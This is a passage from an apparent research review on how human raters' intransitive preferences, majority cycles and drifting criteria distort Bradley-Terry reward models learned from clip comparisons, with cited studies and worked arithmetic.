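The closest evidence from video concerns people's manual skill. In *Who's Better?*, Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas (2017) asked crowd workers which of two videos showed more skill at rolling dough, drawing or using chopsticks. Four workers judged each pair, and they could not declare a tie. The team looked for cycles and found one in the three tasks combined.

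However, they searched only pairs on which all four workers agreed, which were 34% of pairs for dough-rolling and 62% to 69% for the others. This filter removes most cycles that come from noise. If four identical Bradley-Terry raters agree, the odds that they are right are the fourth power of one rater's odds, so the filter has the same effect as multiplying every reward gap by four. In the 70% example, the cycle rate would fall from 15% to 0.2%. Finding only one cycle therefore suggests that firm group preferences about skill are nearly always transitive, but it is weak evidence about individual answers.

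The best count of intransitive judgements comes from comparisons of text. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. They used 12 searches with 12 pages each and collected judgements on every pair of pages within a search, which gave 2,640 triples. At least three workers judged each pair, and the team combined their answers by a weighted vote. One group of workers had to pick a winner, while another could also call a tie.

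When workers had to choose, 96% of triples were transitive, with a range of 91% to 100% across searches. When they could call a tie, only 75% were. At first sight ties seem to make people much less consistent, but the breakdown suggests otherwise:

| Combined answers in the triple | Triples | Intransitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ties not allowed | 2,640 | 97 (4%) |
| Ties allowed, none in the triple | 566 | 11 (2%) |
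| Ties allowed, one in the triple | 1,296 | 127 (10%) |
| Ties allowed, two or three in the triple | 778 | 530 (68%) |

*Totals added up from the published counts for each search.*

When workers could call ties, the number of full cycles, in which each page beats the next, fell from 97 to 11. Most of the intransitive triples had exactly two ties instead. Kułakowski also classes such a triple as inconsistent, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A should tie with C.

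A careful rater can easily break the rule that two options tied with a third must also tie with each other. In the left-turn driving task, speeds within 0.2 metres per second count as a tie, so cars at 10.0, 10.15 and 10.3 metres per second give two ties and one winner. A single ranking by speed explains all three answers if a tie means a small difference rather than exact equality. Researchers who allow ties should therefore count full cycles separately from violations that involve ties.

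The 4% rate of cycles without ties is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, since combined answers that followed the model would produce about as many cycles if neighbouring pages were about 1.8 units apart. Different workers usually judged the three pairs in a triple, so the rate measures the consistency of the group's verdicts more than that of any one worker.

For individuals, Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges compared web pages, and 99% of triples were transitive. This also limits the lapse rate, the share of answers given at random. A rater with a lapse rate of 10% would produce cycles in 4.75% of triples even if every choice were obvious. A cycle rate of 1% implies a lapse rate of no more than about 2%, if answers are otherwise independent and follow a single ranking. Judging web pages takes longer than judging one-second clips, so this limit may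 not apply to clips, but the same calculation would work for them.

### One person, several features

*REBEL* (2024), a paper about training generative models, attributes intransitive preferences to people who judge different pairs by different features and to groups of people with different preferences.

The straight-road driving rules illustrate the first source. Lane-keeping decides the comparison unless the speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, in which case the faster car wins. Suppose car A drives at 20 metres per second, B at 18 and C at 16, and the slower cars keep to the lane better. B beats A and C beats B on lane-keeping, but A beats C on speed because it is 4 metres per second faster. Workers who follow the rules perfectly will all produce this cycle, so they will agree with each other. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception*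 (2020) makes the same general point, that people can agree closely even when each person's choices are inconsistent.

*MAPL* (2026) gives a language model similar instructions for judging a walking robot. Severe stumbles decide the comparison, but smoothness decides it when the difference in stumbling is minor. Preferences should also change gradually, without hard thresholds, but that may not prevent cycles. Suppose a rater uses no threshold and gives extra weight to large differences in stumbles by squaring them, but doesn't square differences in smoothness. Clip A has no stumbles, B has one and C has two, while B is 1.5 points smoother than A, and C is 1.5 points smoother than B. B beats A by 1.5 to 1, and C beats B by the same amount, but A beats C by 4 to 3, which completes a cycle.

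Ignoring small faults doesn't always lead to cycles. Helou and colleagues compared human choices with a ranked list of driving rules. In one example, one car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which broke a higher-priority rule. All 14 raters preferred the second car. The team suggests ignoring a small enough breach of an important rule. If "small" refers to each car's own breach, we can still rank all the cars, because whether a breach counts doesn't depend on what the other car did. Cycles become possible if it refers to the difference between the two cars' breaches. We can't tell from one pair which of these the raters were doing.

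In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) built five gambles to bring out this kind of switching. Across the set, the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Pie charts displayed the chances, so people could easily tell neighbouring gambles apart by prize but not by odds. Eight people chose between each pair 20 times. Many preferred the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart. Tversky concluded that most of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity.

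Tversky had selected these people from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of such a pattern in an earlier session. The experiment is therefore good evidence that switching between features can produce systematic cycles, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Singh and Davidov note that researchers still dispute how common such violations are.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) questions whether this kind of evidence shows cyclic preferences. A person might have a transitive ranking at every moment but change from one ranking to another over time. Suppose someone spends a third of the time with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. They hold each of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person never holds a cyclic preference.

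The mixture explanation can be tested. Every ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any mixture of rankings the probabilities of the three statements must add up to between 1 and 2. In the example above, the probabilities add up to exactly 2. In the last row of the earlier table they add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce that row. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with such mixtures.

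Even if this reply is right that preferences are transitive, Bradley-Terry still doesn't fit. If the person in the example changes rankings at random between questions, 30% of triples will form one cycle and only 4% the reverse, whereas Bradley-Terry requires the two percentages to be equal. A reward model with fixed scores can't reproduce this imbalance, whether it comes from a cyclic preference or a changing one.

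### Majorities that go in circles

The same three rankings can belong to three people. Suppose one rater cares most about a robot's speed, another about its smoothness and a third about its posture:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Smoothness | B | C | A |
| Posture | C | A | B |

Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. With three raters, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each by two votes to one. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, treat this as a reason to stop assuming a single ranking when people with different preferences judge AI agents. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tests a training method on cyclic preferences between agent trajectories, including a mixture of three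 internally consistent populations. The researchers constructed those preferences, so the experiments don't show how often real raters form such groups.

If three people each rank three items at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. This is far below the 25% expected when each pair is judged at random, because each person's own answers are transitive. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' ratings of AI-generated graphics, tests its rate of majority cycles against the rate for random raters. A weak ranking that everyone shares should push the rate below chance, while factions with different but internally consistent preferences should push it above.

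*TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found majority cycles in 7% of pools of AI-generated videos, where a pool is the set of videos made for one request. Nine annotators each ranked up to six videos at a time, so no single ranking could contain a cycle. A pool had about eight videos on average, and eight videos make 56 triples. Three people ranking them at random would produce about three cycles per pool, so finding any cycle in only 7% of pools is very low. The comparison is rough, because the team didn't collect every pair in every pool and dropped pairs without a clear winning answer.

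That low rate is perhaps surprising, since two annotators agreed on only 57% to 62% of pairs when neither video had visible faults. But they agreed on 83% to 85% of pairs when either annotator had rejected one of the videos. Shared dislike of bad videos gives the majority a partial ranking even if people disagree about the good ones. The same effect may occur with clips of a robot early in training, because many show obvious failures.

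Majority cycles can also be absent when individual preferences vary a lot. Cattelan reproduces the choices of 303 students between six universities. Between London and Paris, for example, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 were undecided. None of the 20 triples of universities contains a majority cycle, so the majority preferences fit a single order.

As the number of options grows, the majority's preferences become almost certain to contain at least one cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove this for groups of three or more raters whose rankings come from a broad class of random models. They also prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no cycles. The first result doesn't show that cycles are common. A collection of 1,000 clips contains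 about 166 million triples, so it could have thousands of cycles while more than 99.99% of its triples were transitive.

Researchers need to know who gave each answer to tell majority cycles from individual ones. When one person judges all three pairs, Bradley-Terry predicts that cycles in the two directions are equally likely. This is true for each person separately, so it also holds across raters with different rewards. It may not hold if a different person judges each pair. For example, if each pair were sent at random to one of the speed, smoothness and posture raters above, the forward cycle would appear 30% of the time and the reverse 4% of the time, even though none of them ever makes a mistake.

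## Do raters change their criteria as they label?

A rater can make intransitive choices even if their ranking is consistent at any given moment, because the ranking can change between comparisons. If it changes progressively as they label, their criteria have drifted. For example, a rater might start out preferring the faster robot and end up preferring the smoother one. Several studies describe people changing their criteria, but no published study appears to measure how often this happens while people compare clips of agents.

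### Four changes that look alike

A rater's answers can also change over a session because the rater gets tired, gets better at seeing differences, or sees different clips. To separate these causes from drift, suppose that a rater judges clips by speed and smoothness:

log-odds of choosing clip A = k × (w₁ × A's lead in speed + w₂ × A's lead in smoothness)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the rater's criteria, and k measures how reliably the rater applies them. Fatigue lowers k and practice raises it, but neither changes the ratio of the weights. Drift changes that ratio. The table shows a pair in which A is 1 unit faster and B is 1 unit smoother.

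| What changes | k × w₁ (speed) | k × w₂ (smoothness) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Fatigue halves k | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Practice doubles k | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| The criteria drift | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| In a new pair, B is 3 units smoother | 2 | 1 | 27% |

*By arithmetic.*

The last two rows give the same result, so a researcher who sees only that raters have started to favour smoother clips can't tell whether the raters' criteria or the clips changed. Showing the original pair again would show whether the criteria changed, because a rater with unchanged criteria would still choose A 73% of the time.

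Practice may make a rater better at noticing only one feature, which can look like a change in criteria. Someone who learns to spot small collisions will start to penalise them, and the fitted weight on collisions will rise even though the person disliked collisions all along. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) draws a similar distinction between a demonstrator who may become more skilled at a task and a user of a music recommendation system who may still be finding out which genres they enjoy.

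The clips can also affect the weights directly. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proposes that people compare a pair using only the features that stand out in it, or all the features if none does. A rater who follows this rule will judge early clips by whether the robot falls over. Once the robot has stopped falling, the same rule will lead the rater to judge by speed and smoothness.

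### The can that fell over

Lyu and colleagues give the best description of drift in comparisons of agent behaviour, based on interviews they conducted before designing their labelling interface, FARPLS. Twelve people aged 19 to 28 judged 36 pairs of videos of the can-moving robot arm in random order, which took 15 minutes on average. Afterwards they watched a recording of their screen, recalled what they had been thinking, and answered questions about their criteria.

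One participant at first treated knocking over a can as a serious fault, because the robot would probably be unable to grab it afterwards. He then saw the robot push a can over and still pick it up, so he gave collisions a lower priority. He may have wanted a successful delivery throughout and only learned that a fallen can didn't prevent one. But a reward model fitted to his choices would still combine the answers he gave before and after he changed his priorities. His later answers were better informed, so this kind of drift doesn't necessarily make the labels worse.

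Four participants struggled because they didn't know how much each feature varied. Path length was a common example. A 10-centimetre difference is large if all the paths are between 100 and 120 centimetres long, but small if they range from 100 to 300. Without knowing the range, people couldn't decide how much to prioritise efficiency. Eight of the twelve participants also knew too little about what the robot might do to form criteria that would cover new situations.

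These interviews document changes in raters' criteria but don't measure how often they happened or how many answers changed as a result. People who explain their choices afterwards may also remember them as more deliberate than they were.

Raters should learn the range of behaviour quickly in a study like this one. Nine runs make 36 pairs, and in random order a rater would see about eight of the nine runs within the first eight pairs. During live training, however, the agent keeps producing new behaviour, so the range keeps changing and raters may never finish learning it.

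The later study with 42 participants offers some indirect evidence. People who used the plain interface gave an average rating of 3.86 out of 7, just below the neutral midpoint, to the statement that their criteria could cover all the new situations in later videos. The FARPLS group, which saw varied runs first and had charts of how features were distributed, averaged 5.05 (p = 0.013). Both groups also took less time per pair as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity with the task and with their own criteria, but bored raters would speed up too, and one participant in the interviews had called the work "incredibly tedious".

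### Good dogs and bad dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent's past affects how people judge it. They asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The workers learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of each behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

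After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The feedback did not affect the dog, because the team had programmed all three of its runs in advance. The dog showed its usual behaviour in the first two runs, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The team compared the feedback on the first step of that third run, which was the same for every dog.

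| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step from a dog that had been bad and to punish it from the others. The bad condition differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both). MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people reward improvement over the agent's current behaviour, which they model with the advantage function:

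advantage = value of this action − expected value of the agent's usual behaviour

That can't be the whole explanation. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet its mean feedback was well below zero (p < 0.01). The workers probably also compared the dog with the shortest route, or became impatient with a dog that hadn't responded to two runs of feedback.

The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's idea of a good route changed. Each worker saw only one kind of dog, and all of them gave evaluative feedback, meaning rewards or punishments intended to influence what the dog did next. A trainer can praise a clumsy first attempt and scold the same performance a month later without changing their opinion of how good it is.

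### Does comparing clips side by side remove the effect?

In theory, a comparison removes one kind of drift completely. Suppose the rater judges each clip against an expected standard b, which rises as the agent improves. The rater's impression of the first clip is R_A − b and of the second R_B − b, so the difference between them is

(R_A − b) − (R_B − b) = R_A − R_B

When a rater compares two behaviours side by side, a shift in the rater's overall standard, however large, applies to both and doesn't affect which one the rater prefers. If the virtual dog's trainers had compared two routes this way, becoming more or less generous overall would not have changed their choice.

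This is an advantage over scores, which depend on what the rater saw before. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reviews evidence that judges who see items in sequence tend to rank later ones higher, and that an item's rank correlates with the ranks of those before it. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of touch, lists lower sensitivity to earlier stimuli as one advantage of adding paired comparisons to ratings.

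In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people rated two robots for cuteness, one designed to be cute and one not. The cute robot scored 0.57 points higher among people rating their first robot and 1.86 points higher among those rating their second. The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second, although individual ratings varied widely. The cute robot scored higher either way, so viewing order would not have reversed the ranking in a comparison, but it may have changed the apparent size of the gap.

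Comparison doesn't help when raters change how they weight the criteria. It can also fail when the standard they expect changes, if they mind a shortfall more than they value a surplus. Suppose a rater counts every unit below the expected speed twice. Clip A has a speed of 6 and clip B a speed of 4, but B is 3 units smoother. When the rater expects a speed of 4, A's 2-unit lead on speed is smaller than B's 3-unit lead on smoothness, so B wins. After watching faster robots, the rater expects 6. B is now 2 units short, which counts as 4 and outweighs its lead on smoothness, so A wins.

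Agent behaviour that people have already seen can influence their side-by-side choices. In the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had first seen the car crash chose more cautiously than people who had seen it drive well. The study compared different people, though, so it doesn't show how far one person's choices would move over a session.

### Graders of language-model output

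The term "criteria drift" comes from research on text. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using a tool for checking the output of language models. The standard task was to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, often from the tool's suggestions, and marked individual outputs good or bad. The tool then looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

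Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of drift, both in the same five of their nine participants. These five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The researchers describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

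One of the two raters who wanted to relax the proper-noun rule also twice marked an output as bad, though they didn't think it was, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A rater who does this will keep giving their old answers after changing their mind, so a test that repeats items will miss the change.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then again after reading a model's response. The criteria changed between the two stages. They also became more alike across groups, because people wrote the second set around features in the response. If the same happens with clips, raters who watch the same videos may agree more over time, even if each moves away from their original criteria.

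Both studies invited people to develop their own criteria, so they probably show more drift than we should expect from raters with detailed instructions. The Hopper raters, for example, knew from the start that movement to the right mattered most. Drift seems more likely when raters are asked which clip looks more human, or simply which is better.

### Criteria that change along with the agent

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) comes closest to tracking criteria over a series of robot comparisons. Annotators watched two videos side by side and said which robot did better on each of several criteria. In a toast-plating task, they named the criteria themselves and used 41 different labels over 295 pairs. In another task, where a robot folded shorts over several rounds of training, labels from early rounds mostly concerned whether each fold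 happened at all, while those from later rounds concerned wrinkles and final alignment.

Torne and colleagues conclude that annotators became more perfectionist as the robot improved. That may be right, but annotators with fixed criteria could produce the same pattern. If half of the early runs complete a fold, the two runs in a random pair will differ on that fold half the time. Once every run completes it, no pair differs on it, and annotators who still have to choose must look at something else. The team also discarded answers that rated two runs equal on a criterion, which could lower the share of labels about folds if the published shares exclude those answers. It is also unclear how freely annotators could choose their criteria, because the paper describes the criteria for this task as the annotators' own in one passage and as predefined in another.

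In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) propose that people reward an agent for exploring early in training and later penalise the same behaviour because they expect the agent to head for the goal. They used feedback from 50 people who had continuously rated agents in three games for 5 to 10 minutes each. When they plotted short stretches of play so that similar ones appeared close together, neighbouring points often had very different ratings.

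Ji and Chen take this as support for drift, but they coloured the points by rating, not by time. A rater who scored at random throughout would produce the same picture. They therefore compare ratings only within 5-second windows, in which criteria have little time to change. Each window contains ten ratings, which gives 45 pairs. This is a sensible precaution against drift, but it doesn't test whether drift occurred.

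Preferences can also change over weeks. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over three weeks and increasingly agreed that they would rather have the robot ask others to move or help than do the asking themselves. Here too, the situation changed along with the person, since the crowds differed from session to session.

### Measuring reliability within a session

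Researchers have measured drift over a session more carefully in image labelling, where answers can be right or wrong. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalysed labels from 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the second 100.

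Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. Harder pictures don't explain the falls, because other workers stayed accurate on the same ones. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the average in this dataset, we would expect chance to produce a fall that large in only about one worker, though less accurate workers fluctuate more. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered.

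Large declines were therefore real but rare, affecting 0.7% of workers. These workers became less reliable rather than changing their criteria for what counts as a truck, so the analysis can't show how often criteria drift in tasks that depend on judgement. It does show that passing an attention check doesn't guarantee steady work, and that researchers can separate a change in the rater from a change in the material when many people judge the same items.

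Even when there is a correct answer, accuracy alone may not show whether raters have changed their criterion. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become less able to tell normal from abnormal, which would probably also have made them miss more cancers, or they may have become more willing to call something suspicious, which would have made them miss fewer.

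A small text study shows how to check for drift when there is no correct answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers. Their labels included whether they found each example annoying. The examples came in random order with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67.

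The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each of two batches but rose between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for examples from 2026. The annotator labelled the batches on different days, the second after the researchers had analysed the first. The repeats can't confirm a change, because only two of this annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. The study used an exact McNemar test, which checks whether changes in the two directions are equally likely. Even when all the changes are in one direction, the test needs at least six to reach p < 0.05.

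### How to test for drift in clip comparisons

A good test would repeat pairs at several points in a session, estimate the rater's weights early and late, and shuffle the order of the clips. If the rater chooses a particular clip from a repeated pair with probability p early in the session and q late in the session, the two answers match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Change in the chance of choosing A | Same answer, both showings early | Same answer, both showings late | Same answer, one early and one late |
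|---|---|---|---|
| None: 80% throughout | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Fatigue: 80% to 60% | 68% | 52% | 56% |
| Practice: 80% to 95% | 68% | 90.5% | 77% |
| Drift: 80% to 20% | 68% | 68% | 32% |

*By arithmetic, assuming two possible answers and no memory of earlier ones.*

If fatigue makes a rater less certain about every pair, or practice makes them more certain about every pair, the last rate must lie between the other two. It can fall below both only if some preferences reversed, or if the rater became more certain about some pairs and less certain about others. A shift in how the rater weights the criteria would have this effect.

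Small changes are hard to detect this way. For a single pair, the average of the first two rates exceeds the third by (p − q)², so a shift from 80% to 60% produces a gap of only 4 percentage points. Researchers would need about 360 independent repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 68% to 58%. The 21 people who used the plain interface in the robot-arm study gave 210 repeats in total.

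Memory complicates the comparison because two early showings of a pair are usually closer together than an early and a late one. Raters may remember their first answer better when both showings are early and repeat it, which would make early–late agreement look low by comparison. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same delay at different points in the labelling, such as between positions 5 and 45 and between positions 105 and 145. If criteria settle as raters learn what the robot can do, agreement should be lower across the first interval than across the second.

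Repeating items after only one delay doesn't show why raters change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, but without same-day repeats we can't tell how much of the other 32% was drift. *InterSocialBench* (2026) asked people to choose actions for a companion robot in written scenarios and showed each person one item twice. The top choice was the same both times in 43 of 99 cases. The paper notes that a single repeat can't separate inattention from a changing preference.

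Repeated comparisons can show that a rater's answers have changed, but not why. To find out, researchers could record features such as speed, path length and collisions for every clip, fit the log-odds formula separately to each rater's early and late answers, and compare the weights. If all the weights shrink together, the rater has become less reliable. If collisions lose weight while path length gains it, the criteria have probably drifted. This method requires clips in which the features vary separately, because researchers can't estimate separate weights for speed and smoothness if every fast robot is also jerky.

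Researchers could add a few factual questions, such as which robot hit the table, to rule out the possibility that raters' labels change only because they get better at noticing what happens. A rater who answers these questions equally well throughout but stops penalising collisions has changed criteria.

Showing clips in random order keeps changes in the clips from being mistaken for changes in the rater's criteria. This is difficult during live training, because clips of a fully trained agent don't exist at the start. Teams could save some early pairs and mix them in with later ones, or run the test on a finished collection that covers all stages of training.

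Researchers would need better records to tell whether raters change their criteria as they label. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that preference datasets for language models often include timestamps but usually lack any record of what each rater had seen before, how long they had been working or when they took breaks. They suggest that stressful working conditions could shift the preferences of many raters in the same direction, and they offer a plan for testing this but no measurements.

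Some existing datasets could offer early evidence on whether raters change their criteria. The robot-arm study inserted repeats throughout the session, but its published consistency scores average over early and late ones. The Minecraft comparisons by Milani and colleagues used a fixed set of agents and include a written reason for every choice. If the data record the order of each person's answers, researchers could count how often people mentioned each feature at the start and at the end.

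## What do these departures do to a Bradley-Terry reward?

The usual fit gives each clip one score, whether the raters were careful, were distracted or changed their criteria halfway through. The calculations below show which scores each kind of departure produces, assuming that the reward model can give any clip any score and that there are enough labels to make sampling error negligible. More data therefore wouldn't remove any distortion in these scores.

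### Random flips shrink the large gaps most

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that 10% of their answers come out reversed, however obvious the choice. If P is the chance of choosing the better clip before the flips, the chance afterwards is

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × (1 − P) = 0.8 × P + 0.1

The fitted gap is the log-odds of P′. For a true gap of 4, P is 98.2% and P′ is 88.6%, so the fitted gap is ln(0.886 / 0.114), or 2.05.

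| True gap | Better clip chosen, no flips | Better clip chosen, 10% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

*By arithmetic.*

A larger true gap still produces a larger fitted gap, but the flips change the proportions. The fitted gap for a true gap of 4 is only 2.6 times the fitted gap for a true gap of 1, rather than four times, and no fitted gap can exceed 2.20.

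This matters when an agent has to trade one thing against another. Suppose the raters' true values are −4 for a collision and +1 for driving fast, and each pair of clips differs in only one of these. Under those values, driving fast is worthwhile if it adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance of a collision. The fitted reward assigns −2.05 to a collision and +0.78 to driving fast, which raises the limit to 38 points. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore take some risks that aren't worthwhile under the raters' own values.

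A 10% flip rate is the same as a 20% lapse rate. The random term from 2017 assumes half as many errors, so here it would only partly restore the gaps, to 2.56 and 0.87. Bradley-Terry noise itself does not shrink the gaps, because the formula already allows for mistakes on close pairs.

### Two criteria, one score

Suppose clip A is 2 units better than clip B by the criterion a rater uses early, and 2 units worse by the criterion the rater uses later. The rater chooses A 88% of the time early and 12% of the time late. If half the labels come from each period, A wins 50% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0, as it would be if the rater had no preference. If 70% of the labels are early, A wins 65% and the fitted gap is 0.63.

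| Share of early labels | A's lead, early criterion | A's lead, late criterion | Average lead | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 0.07 |

*By arithmetic. The average lead weights each criterion by its share of the labels.*

In the last row, the fit puts A slightly ahead although A is worse on average. The late criterion counts heavily against A, but each answer records only which clip won, not by how much. If A trails by 4 instead of 2, its chance of winning falls from 12% to 2%, which barely changes its overall win rate.

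The arithmetic is the same if the two criteria belong to two groups of raters. If 70% of people mildly prefer a fast robot and 30% strongly dislike it, the fitted reward will slightly favour speed. The formula produces this compromise without anyone having chosen it, and whether it is the right one is debatable.

### Drift while the agent improves

If raters saw the same mixture of clips throughout, a change of criterion would at least produce contradictory answers. A rater might favour the faster of two robots on Monday and the smoother one on Friday, and no reward model could predict both answers well. The loss would stay high, and comparing early answers with late ones could reveal the change of criterion.

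Live training removes most of the contradictions, because early pairs show a robot that barely moves and later pairs show one that runs. If the rater meanwhile switches from speed to smoothness, a flexible reward model can fit all the answers by rewarding speed in slow robots and smoothness in fast ones. A rater who always thought speed mattered only up to a jog would have given the same answers. The loss is low in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is true. The difference matters if a new agent later trains on the finished reward, because the reward will score its early behaviour on a criterion that the rater may have abandoned.

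*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that in reward learning, unlike in an ordinary election, the candidates can change while people vote. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes letting the reward depend on time for language models, but that alone would not show whether the rater or the material had changed.

Live training also leaves fewer comparisons linking early clips to late ones. Ibarz and colleagues drew clips from each round of training as it finished, so raters presumably saw mostly pairs of similar age. A typical clip wins about half its comparisons against clips of similar age, whether it comes from early or late in training. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated this kind of design, in which strong items are mostly compared with other strong items. Scores based on average wins did badly because they mainly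 reflected how often an item beat others of similar strength.

The Bradley-Terry formula can allow for the strength of the opposition, as chess ratings do, but only through chains of comparisons that connect the two groups. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that the error in a fitted gap depends on how well the comparisons connect the two items, even when every assumption of the model holds. Their measure treats comparisons like wires in an electrical circuit, so the error is small when many short paths connect the two items. For example, 25 answers about two closely matched clips give a standard error of about 0.4 on the gap between them. If only a chain of ten such pairs connects two clips, the standard error is about 1.3. Neural reward models can also connect clips that look alike, but this may not help with a slow shuffle and a fast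 run, which may have little in common.

### Cycles

Suppose raters see three pairs of clips equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make every clip's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, because the slope of the log-likelihood for a clip's score is the difference between the two numbers, and that slope is zero at the best fit. Each clip wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three get the same score. The model therefore predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, even though raters prefer one clip in each pair 70% of the time.

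If the comparison between A and C is left out, the fit puts A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. This matches the remaining answers perfectly, but it implies that A would beat C 84.5% of the time, when raters would choose C 70% of the time. Leaving out A and B instead would give the order B, C, A, and leaving out B and C would give C, A, B. Any of the three clips can therefore come first, depending on which comparison the researchers left out.

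The result also changes if raters see all three pairs but see one of them more or less often than the others:

| Frequency of the C–A pair, compared with each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| One tenth as often | 0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Half as often | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

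*By arithmetic, with B's score set to 0.*

The raters' preferences are the same in every row, but the ranking in the last row is the reverse of the ranking in the first. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that such distortions are worst when the data record only who won, as most clip comparisons do.

### The fit depends on which pairs raters see

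The condition on wins also explains what happens when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples in the paper include who the rater is, the date and the objective the rater was told to apply, so the term covers both differences between raters and drift. The paper includes a proof that if the pairs are a uniform random sample, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of winning against the others.

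The Bradley-Terry ranking can differ from what most raters want. Suppose three raters rank three clips A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Clip A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. Clip B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fit therefore gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's.

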